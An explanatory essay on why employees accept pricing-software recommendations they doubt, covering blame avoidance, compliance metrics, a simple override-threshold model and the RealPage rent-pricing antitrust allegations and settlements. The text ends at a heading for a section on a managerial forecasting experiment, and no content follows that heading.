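# Why pricing staff follow software they doubt: blame avoidance and performance metrics

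## Why an employee who doubts a price may still accept it

Pricing software estimates how customers will respond to different prices and recommends a price for each product, room, flat or insurance policy that a company sells. Some companies let the software set prices directly. Many others have an employee decide whether to accept each recommendation or override it, which means setting a different price. This makes sense because the employee may have private information, meaning facts about a product, property or customer that are missing from the software's data. She may also act as a human check, a person who can and does stop or change a wrong automated decision.

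Both reasons depend on her willingness to disagree with the software. Companies can easily measure adherence, which is how often, or how closely, final prices match the recommendations. High adherence is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the software is very good or that staff are deferring to it, accepting figures they think are wrong. When staff defer, the company loses the judgement it pays them for, though their names are still on the decisions.

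### A working day with pricing software

In this invented example, an employee sets room rates for a mid-sized hotel. One morning the software recommends forty prices, each for a room type and a date. Most look reasonable, and she accepts them within a few minutes. But €118 a night for a Saturday three weeks away looks too low to her. The receptionist told her the day before that a wedding party had phoned to ask about forty rooms. The party hasn't booked yet, so the enquiry isn't in the booking data. She thinks €149 would be right.

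She can accept the software's price of €118 with one click. To charge €149, she has to type the figure, pick a reason from a list and add a sentence of explanation. Her employer requires the reason and explanation under a justification rule, which sets out which decisions an employee must explain, to whom, and when. At her hotel, the rule covers only overrides. The allegations against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, involve a rule of this kind.

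At the end of the month her supervisor opens a report that gives her acceptance rate and lists each override, with her explanation and what happened to the rooms afterwards. The acceptance rate counts towards her annual review, which makes it a compliance metric, a measure of adherence that an employer uses to judge, pay or discipline staff. If she accepted €118 and the wedding guests took all forty rooms but would have paid €149, the hotel lost €1,240 a night. The report shows only a full hotel, so the supervisor never learns of the error. But if she overrode the software and the wedding party went elsewhere because of the price, the report shows forty empty rooms next to her name.

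*Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) describes much the same position for employees in general when their organisations introduce decision-support software. These employees usually have no say in whether to use it but remain responsible for the results. Their employers expect them to decide faster than before while checking suggestions they may only partly understand.

### Four reasons for accepting

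She might accept €118 because she believes it is right. The software has years of booking data, so after seeing its figure she may conclude that the wedding enquiry probably won't lead to a booking. She then no longer doubts the price, so she isn't deferring to the software. She may still be trusting it too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias, but the remedy for that would be better information about when the software fails.

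She might accept the price to save effort. She may doubt it but decide that €31 a room isn't worth five minutes of typing, or she may have no doubt because she didn't look. Adensamer and colleagues call monitoring a system too loosely "complacency". They cite a laboratory study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey in which a fault-diagnosis aid worked well for a while and then gave faulty advice. Every participant was complacent to some extent, because they had checked too little of the information available to them.

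A compliance metric gives her a different reason to accept the price. Each override lowers her acceptance rate, whatever the rooms sell for. Even if she were certain about the wedding, she might accept the software's price to keep her acceptance rate above the target.

The last reason is blame avoidance, which means she chooses the action that lowers the personal blame she expects if things go wrong. Her choice then depends on a blame asymmetry, the difference between the blame for a failed override and the blame for a failed acceptance. *Managerial advice-taking*, an experiment with managers by Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, similarly distinguishes between taking advice to make a forecast more accurate and taking it to share responsibility for the forecast.

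All four reasons produce the same click, so acceptance logs alone can't separate them. Other evidence could.

A company can test whether an employee believes a recommendation by having her write down her own price, and her confidence in it, before and after she sees the software's. Suppose she first writes €149 and the software recommends €118. If she then changes her own price to €118, she believes the recommendation, but if she still writes €149 and accepts €118 anyway, she is deferring. The test probably changes the behaviour it measures, though. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) cites experiments by Green and Chen and by Fogliato and colleagues in which people followed recommendations more closely when they saw them first than when they had already given a provisional judgement. So a company that asks for prices in advance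 will likely see its employees follow the software less than before.

A company can test whether effort matters by varying the work an override takes. If overrides rise when they take one click, or fall late on a busy afternoon, then effort matters. The company can also plant a few faulty recommendations and check whether staff open the supporting data. Someone who never opened it was saving effort, but someone who opened it, noted the fault and accepted anyway had another reason. A rule requiring staff to justify overrides makes this comparison harder to interpret, because writing a justification takes time and creates a record that a supervisor may read. Requiring the same written sentence for a sample of acceptances would make the amount of typing equal. Comparing cases where supervisors read the explanations with cases where nobody does would then isolate the effect of being seen by a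 supervisor.

An employee who must accept 95% of a thousand monthly recommendations can override fifty. If this target drives staff behaviour, acceptance rates should bunch just above 95%, and an employee who has used her fifty overrides should start accepting recommendations she would have rejected two weeks earlier. If the target is removed, the bunching should disappear even if supervisors treat failures exactly as before.

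People can blame an employee for overriding the software only if they know the employee set the price. To test whether fear of blame discourages overrides, the month-end report could show prices and results but leave out whether the software or the employee set each price. This would not change the employee's belief about a price, the effort of typing in a different one, or the performance metric (if a separate system calculates it). If overrides increased, fear of blame had been holding them down.

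### Blame avoidance and defensive decisions

The theory of blame avoidance comes from political science. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He attributed this to voters' negativity bias, which makes them more sensitive to real or potential losses than to gains. To avoid blame, politicians keep contentious issues off the agenda, look for scapegoats, leave difficult decisions to others and switch to popular positions. They also give up discretion, even when it would have given them good opportunities to claim credit.

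The surrender of discretion applies most directly to pricing staff. An employee who may change a price has a little discretion, and gives it up by accepting the recommendation. But the comparison with politicians is an analogy. Voters see only a fraction of what a politician decides, while a supervisor may have a log of every click, and could use it to praise good overrides as easily as to punish bad ones. Weaver's theory is a reason to look for blame avoidance at work, but it doesn't show how much to expect in a pricing department.

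In *C. Y. A*, short for "cover your ass", Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) study defensive decisions, in which a manager deliberately picks an option she thinks is worse for the organisation because it protects her. Their opening example is a manager who has already made up her mind but hires consultants so that they can take the blame if the plan fails. A recommended price could serve the same purpose more cheaply, since the company has already paid for the software.

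In one survey, 950 managers in a large German public administration said how many of their ten most important decisions of the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5. Eighty per cent reported at least one, and 17% said that at least half were defensive. Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their teams treated failure as something to learn from and didn't look for a culprit (a correlation of −0.31), and somewhat fewer when they felt able to speak up to their superiors (−0.15). These links are real but modest. A regression that included both, along with age, experience, job satisfaction and other controls, accounted for about 13% of the variation in how many defensive decisions managers reported.

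Avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates accounted for 35% of the managers' examples, and giving way to pressure from superiors for 19%. One manager described offering a post to an internal candidate because superiors wanted that person, despite being fairly confident that an outsider would do the job better. Very few of the examples involved fear of legal consequences, which matters a lot to doctors.

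None of these managers was deciding whether to follow software, and all the figures are self-reports from one organisation. Artinger and colleagues regard the figures as conservative, since people tend to underreport defensive decisions and senior managers who feared the answers may not have passed the survey on. The definition and the survey question are also too broad to separate two motives that pricing staff may have. The definition covers protection from any negative consequence, so an employee who accepts a bad price would count as defensive whether she wanted to keep her acceptance rate up or to avoid blame for empty rooms.

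Under this definition, a defensive decision need not be cautious from the organisation's point of view. Artinger and colleagues mention investors before the 2008 financial crisis who thought an asset overvalued but bought it because everyone else was buying. Accepting a recommended price can likewise be safe for the employee and reckless for the company. *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) puts the opportunities one organisation lost through defensive decisions at 10.8% of its annual revenue. The paper presents this as a first estimate, and the figure offers little evidence about pricing in particular.

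### A simple rule for when she overrides

The following rule uses hypothetical numbers to illustrate how strong a doubt must be before an employee acts on it.

Let $p$ be her confidence that the recommendation is wrong and her own price right. Let $F$ be the blame she expects for a failed acceptance, $O$ the blame she expects for a failed override, and $c$ the personal cost of any override, successful or not. If she accepts, she expects blame of $pF$. If she overrides, she expects blame of $(1-p)O$ and pays $c$ for certain. So she overrides only if

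$$pF > (1-p)O + c, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{O+c}{F+O}.$$

This formula includes all four reasons. Belief in the software lowers $p$. Effort and the compliance metric are both part of $c$, because she faces them however the price turns out. Blame avoidance enters through $F$ and $O$.

If both kinds of failure bring equal blame and overriding has no other cost ($F=O=1$, $c=0$), the threshold is 1/2, so the employee overrides whenever she thinks she is more likely to be right than the software. Adding a cost of half a unit for any override ($c=0.5$) raises the threshold to 1.5/2, or 0.75. If a failed override also brings five times the blame of a failed acceptance ($O=5$), the threshold rises to 5.5/6, or about 0.92. When $F=1$ and $c=1$, the threshold is $(O+1)/(1+O)$, which equals 1 for every value of $O$. Even an employee who is certain she is right then gains nothing by overriding,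 so she accepts the software's price.

Blame and flat costs therefore have different effects at the top of the scale. With $c=0$ the threshold is $O/(F+O)$, and however large $O$ gets this stays below 1 as long as a failed acceptance brings any blame at all. Blame asymmetry alone can silence almost every doubt, but a certain employee will still speak up, because she expects no failure for which anyone could blame her. A flat cost as large as $F$ silences her too. (This also suggests a test. If staff accept prices that they know to be wrong, fear of being blamed for a failed override can't be the whole explanation.)

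A hypothetical example shows how the thresholds affect a company's prices. Staff review 1,000 recommendations, which is five weeks of work at forty a day, and doubt 170 of them: 100 with 60% confidence, 50 with 80% and 20 with 95%. If their confidence matches their accuracy, they are right about 60, 40 and 19 of these, or 119 in all.

| Blame and costs | Confidence needed | Overrides | Errors caught | Right prices spoiled | Acceptance rate |
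| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $F=1$, $O=1$, $c=0$ | 0.50 | 170 | 119 | 51 | 83% |
| $F=1$, $O=1$, $c=0.5$ | 0.75 | 70 | 59 | 11 | 93% |
| $F=1$, $O=5$, $c=0.5$ | about 0.92 | 20 | 19 | 1 | 98% |
| $F=1$, any $O$, $c=1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Errors caught fall from 119 to 59 to 19 to none. Overrides also spoil some prices that were right, so a fairer measure is errors caught minus prices spoiled, which falls from 68 to 48 to 18 to 0. Yet everything a supervisor is likely to track improves. Acceptance rises from 83% to 100%, and the share of overrides that prove correct rises from 70% to 84% to 95%, because the employee overrides only when her doubts are strongest. A supervisor looking at the row with 98% acceptance would see excellent software and a careful employee who rarely overrides it and is nearly always right when she does, but would not see the 100 errors she suspected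 and let through.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, some of which favour overriding. The most important is that both kinds of error cost the company the same, which makes 0.50 the threshold the company would want. That is false for the hotel. If €149 is the right price, accepting €118 loses €31 a room. If €149 is wrong and the room stays empty, the override loses €118 (ignoring savings such as cleaning). The company should therefore want her to override only when her confidence exceeds 118/149, or about 0.79. She would then make the same 70 overrides as in the second row of the table, so the half-unit cost that looked like a distortion would lead to the decisions the company wants.

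The example also assumes that staff know how reliable their doubts are. If they are right about only 40 of the 100 weakest doubts, acting on those corrects 40 errors but spoils 60 good prices, so a company is right to discourage it. This is probably the best argument for discouraging overrides in general, though only moderately, since strong doubts can still be worth hearing.

Three other simplifications matter less but are worth knowing about:

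- Exactly one of the two prices is right. In practice both may be somewhat off. The 830 recommendations that nobody doubts may also contain errors, and the table leaves those out.
- Nobody praises a successful override. If success brought credit worth 1, the threshold in the third row would drop from about 0.92 to 5.5/7, or 0.79.
- $F$ and $O$ are expected blame, so they include the chance that anyone notices. Suppose both failures would bring equal blame if discovered, but the supervisor traces only one failed acceptance in five. Then $F$ is 0.2, and the threshold is 1/1.2, or 0.83, without any metric or any special hostility to overrides.

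If a supervisor instead blames staff twice as much for accepting a bad recommendation as for a failed override ($F=2$, $O=1$), the threshold falls to one third when $c=0$. Staff then override more often than a company that loses equally from either mistake would like.

### When a recommendation changes what the employee wants

The employee in this rule cares only about blame and her own costs. McLaughlin and Spiess start with a more loyal employee. They use a principal-agent model, the standard way in economics to study one party who relies on another to act. The principal designs the software and the agent makes the decision. The agent shares all of the principal's losses, but she also suffers an extra loss of her own if she departs from the recommendation and turns out to be wrong.

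Their examples are judges, doctors and hiring managers, but the model translates easily to the hotel. Let the choice be between cutting the rate, which is safe because the room will sell, and holding it, which is risky because demand may be weak. Cutting when demand is strong loses margin $m$. Holding when demand is weak loses $e$, the cost of an empty room. Without any recommendation she should hold the rate if she puts the chance of weak demand at or below $m/(m+e)$. Now the software recommends a cut, and an extra penalty $\Delta$ awaits her if she holds and the room stays empty. Her threshold drops to

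$$\frac{m}{m+e+\Delta}.$$

With $m=e=\Delta=1$, it drops from one half to one third. Suppose that she first put the chance of weak demand at 25%, and that the recommendation, which carries real information, moves her to 40%. That is a change in belief, and a useful one. At 40% the company would still want her to hold the rate. She cuts it, because 40% is above her new threshold, and this second effect is a change in what she prefers. (In the notation of the simple rule, $F=1$, $O=2$ and $c=0$: she needs to be 67% confident that the software is wrong and she is only 60% confident.)

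One of the paper's examples shows how much this can reduce accuracy. The employee and the software each have a private signal between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and demand is weak whenever the two add up to 1 or more. The paper doesn't specify the sizes of the losses, but if both kinds of error are equally bad, an employee with only her own signal errs a quarter of the time. If she also gets a recommendation and can weigh it freely, she errs an eighth of the time. If the penalties for departing from it are so heavy that she always follows it, she errs a quarter of the time again, because her own signal no longer affects her decision. The two signals are equally good in this example. If the software's information were much worse than hers, she would do worse with the recommendation than without it, and McLaughlin and Spiess prove that such cases exist. Without the penalty, extra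 information never hurts an employee who interprets recommendations correctly.

The distortion depends on how uncertain the decision is. An employee who is sure of the answer after seeing the recommendation doesn't risk the penalty, so she decides as the company would like. When she is likely to be wrong whatever she does, matching the software's recommendation can become her main consideration. Pricing a wedding party that may never book is much closer to the second case.

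McLaughlin and Spiess give two accounts of where the penalty might come from. The first is institutional. Bad results attract audits and scrutiny, and a decision that went against a recommendation is harder to explain afterwards. They add that some errors are never discovered. Nobody finds out that a rejected job applicant would have been good, just as nobody finds out what the wedding guests would have paid. The second account is psychological and doesn't require a supervisor. If people treat the recommended action as their reference point and weigh losses relative to it more heavily than gains, they behave exactly as if they faced the penalty. For someone who feels losses twice as strongly as gains, the penalty equals the ordinary cost of the error, as in the calculation above. This makes it harder to tell from behaviour alone whether an employee is avoiding blame, because one who would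 simply feel worse about her own mistake than about the software's would also defer, even if her supervisor couldn't see her overrides.

In an extension of the model, any departure from the recommendation brings a fixed loss, whether or not it proves wrong. This loss is $c$ in the simple rule. If either error brings a loss of 1 and $c$ is 0.5, the employee must be more than 75% confident that the recommendation is wrong before she departs from it. If $c$ is large enough, she follows the recommendation even when she knows it is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess think this extension is less realistic for the judges and doctors they consider, but say that it fits cases where the designer penalizes every deviation regardless of the result. A compliance metric penalizes deviations in this way.

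They also mention that the penalty can help when the employee's goals differ from the company's. Pushing her towards the recommendation may then improve decisions, even though some of her private information goes unused. For example, a hotel employee whose bonus depends on filling rooms might cut rates far too readily, so a penalty for undercutting the software could be worth having.

### Withholding some recommendations

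McLaughlin and Spiess take the penalty as given and propose changing the software. If staff are too reluctant to go against one kind of recommendation, the software should make that kind less often. In the hotel, it would recommend a cut only when the case for cutting was stronger than the company would require if it were setting the rate itself. The software could also give a neutral answer, in effect "don't know", when it has no strong evidence either way. The employee then has no recommendation to depart from, so she can use what she knows. She also learns that the software's data point to neither course. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that if the software can give this third answer, and no penalty is attached to it, some way of giving recommendations does at least as well as the software alone or the employee alone, whichever is better.

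Many systems display a score without explicit advice, such as a 55% chance of weak demand, but staff may still read it as a recommendation to cut. The paper's proposal is to hide scores in the middle of the range. This discards information, and with an employee who faced no penalty it could only make things worse. The case for it is clearest around 50%. Scores of 49% and 51% are almost the same as evidence, but an employee who faces a penalty may respond to them very differently. In another of the paper's examples, the penalty is as large as the loss from an error, and the employee has her own signal, which runs from 0 to 1, with high values pointing to weak demand. She holds the rate if her signal is under about 0.5 when the score is just below 50%, but only if it is under about 0.17 when the score is just above. Hiding scores close to 50% therefore removes a large distortion and loses very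 little information.

All of this is theory, and McLaughlin and Spiess report no trial of it. A company would have to ensure that employees face no penalty for the price they choose when the software recommends none. If the screen shows no figure for Saturday, the employee may take last Saturday's rate as the default, and her supervisor may ask why she departed from it. Withholding a recommendation also doesn't help an employee who was accepting prices to save effort, because she now has to work out a price herself and will probably copy the nearest one. The result on which way to shift the recommendations holds, under some technical assumptions, only when the penalty is small, so it offers little guidance to a company whose staff already accept 98% of the recommendations they see.

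## Apartment rents: how RealPage and landlords monitored staff who rejected prices

The most detailed public account of a rule requiring staff to justify rejecting recommended prices comes from an antitrust case about apartment rents. RealPage estimates that it has at least 80% of the US market for rent-setting software. In August 2024 the federal government and several states sued it, alleging that it used competing landlords' confidential data to recommend rents and helped them raise rents together. They added six landlords as defendants in January 2025. The Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) reprints the amended complaint, which includes a section on how RealPage allegedly got landlords' staff to accept its recommendations.

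No trial has tested these allegations, and RealPage settled without admitting any of them. The complaint quotes RealPage's training material and internal guidance, which is better evidence than a lawyer's summary. But the government chose those quotations to show that landlords were aligning their rents, and it didn't need to establish why a particular employee accepted a particular rent.

### One rejected rent

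Suppose a property manager runs a building where two-bedroom flats rent for $2,000 a month. Overnight the software raises its recommendation to $2,050. She thinks the rent should stay at $2,000 because contractors will start digging up the car park next week. The building and the figures are invented, but the steps that follow are the ones the government alleges.

Each morning she reviews a recommended rent for every floor plan, meaning a group of similar flats. She has until 9:30 to accept each recommendation, keep the previous day's rent or set her own figure. The software lets her accept several or all of the recommendations at once, but she has to reject them one at a time and write "specific business commentary" explaining each rejection.

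Keeping yesterday's rent counts as a rejection, so an employee who distrusts a $50 rise but has no better figure in mind still has to justify leaving the rent unchanged. This makes the rule stricter than it seems, because people with mild doubts usually leave things as they are.

RealPage also specified which reasons for rejecting a price were acceptable. The reason had to be something the model couldn't account for, such as local construction or renovation work in the building, and not just a preference for a different price. The car park would therefore probably qualify. She would find it harder to justify a rejection by saying that the price seems to put off people who view the flats. The software already uses the number of visits and applications, so she would have to explain what visitors had told her that isn't reflected in those counts.

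The property manager's explanation for rejecting a price goes to a pricing advisor, who usually works for RealPage. Within an hour of the morning review, the advisor puts through the prices they both agree on. If the advisor disagrees with the rejection or the reason for it, the dispute goes to the landlord's regional manager, who is typically the property manager's boss. The Department of Justice describes the same route for disagreements about direction, as when the property manager wants to cut a rent and the software recommends raising it. In a training session for one client, a RealPage manager explained that the advisor would then "stop the process and reach out to our partners", meaning the property manager's supervisors.

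Some landlords employ their own revenue managers, so a rejection and its explanation may go to a colleague instead. RealPage requires these managers to pass its course, which lasts several days and has them observe and lead pricing calls and take a written exam.

Before anyone knows whether $2,000 was the right rent, the property manager has written a justification, an advisor has judged it, and her boss may have heard about it. She goes through most of this even if she turns out to be right, so in the threshold rule it is largely a fixed penalty for rejecting the price. If she accepts $2,050, nobody asks her for an explanation that morning, even if the apartments then stand empty because of the digging. One client complained to RealPage that it was "almost like we made it hard to do anything but" accept.

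She could also compromise on $2,020. She would still have to write a comment, but both her price and the software's would be increases, so the advisor would have less reason to call her boss. An employee might move her price towards the recommendation in this way mainly to avoid that call, or because she thought the software was half right.

### Monitoring of landlords and of their staff

The government alleges that RealPage "monitors compliance by landlords", which is a claim about companies. RealPage calculated acceptance rates, but the government doesn't allege that landlords used them to judge individual staff. Its account of how RealPage increased acceptance doesn't mention a report naming employees who overrode recommended rents, a quarterly review of anyone's acceptance rate, or a property manager who lost pay or faced discipline for rejecting rents. The federal allegations therefore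 describe a justification rule and a system of escalation, but not a compliance metric in the strict sense.

The difference may be small for the property manager. A regional manager who settles disputes about a building will soon know who runs it and how often she objects, even without a monthly table. But this is an inference about how offices work, and a regional manager could equally come to respect someone whose objections were usually good.

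The state cases make stronger claims about enforcement but add little detail about individuals. When the District of Columbia sued RealPage and 14 landlords in November 2023, Attorney General Schwalb alleged that the landlords had agreed to delegate their pricing to RealPage. According to JURIST's *DC Attorney General announces anti-trust suit against city’s largest landlords* (2023), he also alleged that RealPage enforced this agreement when a landlord tried to override its price. The Kentucky Attorney General's Office's *Complaint*, filed in July 2025, describes the alleged monitoring in almost the same words as the federal complaint. A footnote explains that the quotations from RealPage and its employees come from the federal complaint, so Kentucky's suit is not independent evidence of RealPage's conduct.

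According to the federal complaint, RealPage trained its advisors to hold an "accountability conversation" with clients who were reluctant to widen their auto-accept settings, not with property managers who had overridden too many recommendations. Auto-accept puts a recommendation into effect without review if the change is small enough. By default, it allowed changes of up to 3% in a day and 8% in a week. At those settings, a rent of $2,000 could rise to $2,160 within a week without anyone at the landlord approving the increases.

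A landlord could change these limits or turn the feature off. But according to the Department of Justice, RealPage trained its advisors to persuade even unwilling clients to switch it on with the limits at 0%, so that it accepted nothing. The advisors then only had to persuade the client to widen the limits. According to internal training material, RealPage hoped clients would eventually trust the software enough to accept all recommendations. With wide limits, a property manager may never have occasion to object to a small rise unless she goes looking for it, whereas escalation discourages her from objecting.

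### Commissions and the measure of success

Landlords who used RealPage's advisory service also agreed to change how they paid leasing agents, who show flats and sign up tenants. The agents' commissions had to "motivate sales behavior that is consistent with the objectives of revenue growth". The complaint doesn't give the old or new commissions. An agent paid a fixed sum for each lease gains from any discount that closes a deal, so a landlord has an ordinary reason to tie some of her pay to the rent.

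The new commissions don't reward leasing agents for following the software's recommendations. An agent whose commission depends on revenue gains nothing from a recommended rent that leaves flats empty, and she might want the property manager to override it. Property managers, not leasing agents, also review the recommendations each morning. At most, the new commissions removed one source of pressure on property managers to cut rents.

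The same landlords agreed that the official measure of the software's performance would be revenue growth rather than occupancy, the share of flats with tenants. A building with 200 flats might let 192 of them at $2,000 a month and collect $384,000, or let 186 at $2,100 and collect $390,600. The higher rent lowers occupancy from 96% to 93% but brings in more money, so revenue is the right measure if that is what the owner wants.

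The agreement covers how the landlord judges the software, but nothing in the alleged terms stops a regional manager from asking a property manager why 14 flats are empty. If he does, the landlord will count the same result as a success for the software and a failure for her. She would then have a reason to override the higher rent, against the landlord's interest. The complaint doesn't allege that this happened.

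RealPage and the landlords each controlled part of this system, so a settlement with RealPage alone can change only some of it.

| Practice | RealPage's part | The landlord's part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written reasons | Built the requirement into the software and told staff what counted as a reason | Could have its own revenue manager read the reasons |
| Disputed rents | Its advisors sent them to the regional manager | The regional manager settled them and dealt with the employee |
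| Auto-accept | Set the default limits and trained advisors to get clients to widen them | Could change the limits or turn the feature off |
| Leasing agents' commissions | Made a change to them a condition of its advisory service | Designed the commissions and paid them |
| Measure of success | Made revenue growth the official measure of the software | Could judge its own staff by other measures |

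The complaint does not describe how regional managers usually ruled, which is probably the most important gap. If they backed the property manager in most disputes, she could learn to tolerate the nuisance of escalation, but if they nearly always backed the advisor, she would soon have stopped objecting.

First-hand evidence from property managers is also limited. The government's passages on acceptance quote no property manager who says she accepted a rent she thought was wrong. The closest case is a property manager at Cortland, one of the landlords in the suit. In September 2021 the manager phoned two competitors for their rents on two- and three-bedroom flats to decide what to do about the software's recommendations. The government cites the calls as an example of competitors sharing sensitive information. The calls also show that the manager didn't accept the recommendations without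 checking them, and looked for a reason to accept or reject them.

### What the acceptance figures show

RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted if the final price for the floor plan is within 1% of it. The Department of Justice reports that, by this definition, the average acceptance rate for new leases nationwide was between 40% and 50% from January 2017 to June 2023.

For more than six years, half or more of the final prices differed from RealPage's recommendation by over 1%, despite the written reasons and the advisors. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that RealPage's procedures stopped staff from disagreeing with its prices. A price that went through in full on auto-accept also counts as accepted, although nobody had to approve it. If auto-accept was common, the people who reviewed recommendations accepted a smaller share of them than the overall average.

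The government argues that RealPage's definition of acceptance is too narrow. Nearly 60% of final prices were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%. The government cites a RealPage employee who thought the gap between the recommended and final price showed the software's influence better than a count of acceptances.

The employee was right that a simple count loses information, but the wider bands can count a rejected recommendation as accepted when the recommended change is small. In the example, the property manager refuses the whole increase and keeps the rent at $2,000. That is 2.4% below the recommended $2,050, so it falls within the 2.5% band, which the government describes as taking account of "partial acceptances". If the software had recommended $2,015, even RealPage's narrow definition, which counts rents within 1% of the recommendation, would have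 recorded an acceptance.

This problem shrinks over time. If the software kept recommending increases and she kept refusing them, the gap would eventually exceed 5%, unless the software based each day's recommendation on the rent she had actually set. So the figure of more than 85% suggests that rents and recommendations moved roughly together over the years. This could be because staff followed the software, or because rents and recommendations were both responding to the same market.

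A better measure would be the share of each recommended change that took effect. If the software recommends raising a $2,000 rent by $50, keeping the rent unchanged scores 0%, setting it at $2,020 scores 40%, and accepting the recommendation scores 100%. If escalation held staff back, small moves in the recommended direction should be common and moves in the opposite direction rare, and the pattern should be weaker where no advisor was involved. RealPage presumably has the data, but the complaint doesn't include it.

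The District of Columbia alleges that landlords there followed the suggested rents more than 90% of the time, according to the trade publication Multifamily Dive. That is far higher than the federal figure, but the two don't necessarily conflict. The federal figure is an average over all landlords nationally and uses the 1% definition, while the District sued 14 particular companies and may have counted acceptances more broadly. With a 5% band, the federal figure would be above 85%. Acceptance rates don't show whether staff believed the suggested rents were right or simply deferred to the software.

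The software still affected the rent a tenant saw after the property manager rejected a recommendation. Once she set the price for the floor plan, the software adjusted it for each flat and length of lease. One adjustment, which could only raise prices, kept too many leases from ending at the same time. Even if she had kept $2,000 as the floor-plan price, the software might have quoted more for a 12-month lease.

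### When escalation corrects a mistake

RealPage's public replies deal mainly with its data and the effect on rents. Its lawyer, Stephen Weissman, complained of misinformation about the software and said its past use of landlords' data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies, according to The MortgagePoint's *RealPage Agrees to Settle Antitrust Lawsuit With DOJ Over Rent Algorithm* (2025). The MortgagePoint also notes that landlords didn't have to follow the suggestions. When Arizona sued, RealPage spokeswoman Jennifer Bowcock said the complaint rested on "a fundamental misunderstanding" of how such software works, according to Fronteras Desk's *Arizona AG targets alleged apartment rental price fixing scheme in Phoenix, Tucson*. These statements don't explain why rejected rents went to an advisor, but a landlord could give a reasonable defence of the practice.

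Property managers make some predictable mistakes. A manager with five empty flats may panic and cut the rent, though the software's recommended rent already reflects those vacancies, so she counts them twice. She may also prefer lower rents because full buildings and contented tenants make her job easier. RealPage claimed that its software curbed landlords' instincts to slash rents in a weak market and to hold rents steady when flats weren't letting. The client at the training session agreed that escalation was useful because it stopped property managers from acting on emotion.

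RealPage's test for a good reason for rejecting a price fits this defence well, because RealPage wanted something the model couldn't account for, which meant private information. An advisor who reads hundreds of explanations should get good at telling a new fact from one the software already has. A regional manager who oversees several buildings may also know that a nearby competitor is about to raise its rents.

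The test does rule out one legitimate kind of objection. The software may have the right facts and still recommend the wrong price, for example because it overestimates how many tenants will accept a rent increase. A property manager who has seen this at every renewal for a year has learned something about the model's errors, but she can't point to a missing fact, so her objection may look like just a preference for another price.

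The alleged process is also a weak way to find mistakes. The advisor reviews only rejections, so bad recommendations that property managers accept are missed. The advisor is also the first to judge a complaint about the software, and usually works for the company that sells it. A landlord who only wanted to catch errors could also have someone check a sample of the acceptances, and could record whether rents did better when the advisor's view prevailed or when the property manager's did.

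Treating RealPage as a case of firms losing their employees' judgement raises another difficulty. If competing landlords are all holding rents high, any one of them can gain by charging slightly less and filling its building. A property manager who cuts the rent would then be right about her own employer's interests, at least in the short run, but would threaten the other landlords' high rents. The Department of Justice makes an argument of this kind, quoting a RealPage vice president who saw "greater good in everybody succeeding" than in landlords competing in a way that held the industry back. On that account, stopping the manager protects landlords as a group at the expense of renters, whereas RealPage's account is that it corrects an error. The advisor's call to the manager's boss would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require knowing whether the rents she wanted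 would have earned her own landlord more.

### The settlements and what they allow

The federal government and RealPage filed their proposed settlement on 24 November 2025. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported on 19 May 2026 that a federal judge in North Carolina had approved it. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. The states that had joined the suit weren't part of the deal, and the North Carolina attorney general's office confirmed that its case was still active, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

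Renters brought a separate class action in Tennessee. The proposed settlements totalled $359,925,000, according to the law firms that announced them (Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld, 2026). IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that 41 landlords and property management companies are paying this sum and that the court gave final approval on 15 October 2026. *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* (Monterose, 2026) also reported the approval. The companies deny wrongdoing, and the court hasn't ruled on the allegations. Claims continue against RealPage and the landlords that haven't settled.

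The federal settlement restricts how RealPage can pressure staff to accept its prices. A second Department of Justice notice titled *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) prints the judgment that the two sides proposed in November. RealPage may not offer software that "prohibits, disincentivizes, or impedes in any way" a user's ability to reject or override a recommendation. It also may not require landlords or their staff to accept recommended rents, offer them incentives to accept, or reward its own employees for getting them to accept. Anyone who uses auto-accept must set the limits individually, so the old defaults of 3% and 8% can apply only if a landlord chooses them.

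Read strictly, the ban on impeding overrides would end the arrangement in which staff can accept rents all at once but must reject them one at a time, with a written reason for each. But the same clause lets landlords record their rejections and overrides in the software. A landlord could therefore decide on its own to make its property managers explain every rejection, and could keep the explanations in the software as before.

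RealPage can also keep its advisors, who may discuss rents and settings with an individual landlord if they use only public data and that landlord's own. The sections on software features and advisors don't mention escalation to a supervisor. RealPage might argue that an advisor who phones the regional manager is giving advice, and the government might reply that the call impedes an override. A court-appointed monitor will check RealPage's compliance for three years, with a possible extension of up to 18 months, and might have to judge whether such calls comply.

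The Department of Justice required stronger personal guarantees from advisors about sharing data than about pressuring property managers to accept prices. Each advisor must swear, under penalty of perjury, that he or she hasn't passed on other landlords' confidential information, but doesn't have to swear that he or she left managers free to disagree. Instead, RealPage's chief lawyer certifies each year that the company has followed the rules on software features, and its antitrust compliance officer audits them.

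Some settlements with individual landlords also restrict efforts to encourage acceptance of recommended rents. The Arizona Attorney General's Office announced a $1 million agreement that bars Weidner, a property company, from using products that "incentivize acceptance" of recommended rents. The DC Attorney General's Office reports in *Attorney General Schwalb Secures $1.4 Million from Two DC Landlords* that Avenue5 and Bell Partners agreed not to encourage others to accept recommended rents. "Others" could literally include the companies' own property managers, but the promise seems mainly aimed at other property owners.

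The federal judgment binds RealPage and those acting together with it. It doesn't stop a landlord from calculating each property manager's acceptance rate and using it in her annual review, so the manager with the dug-up car park would still have a reason to accept $2,050. The government was trying to stop competing landlords from pricing together, and a landlord that independently presses its own staff to follow software built on its own data may not threaten competition.

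## An experiment in which managers could avoid explaining a bad forecast

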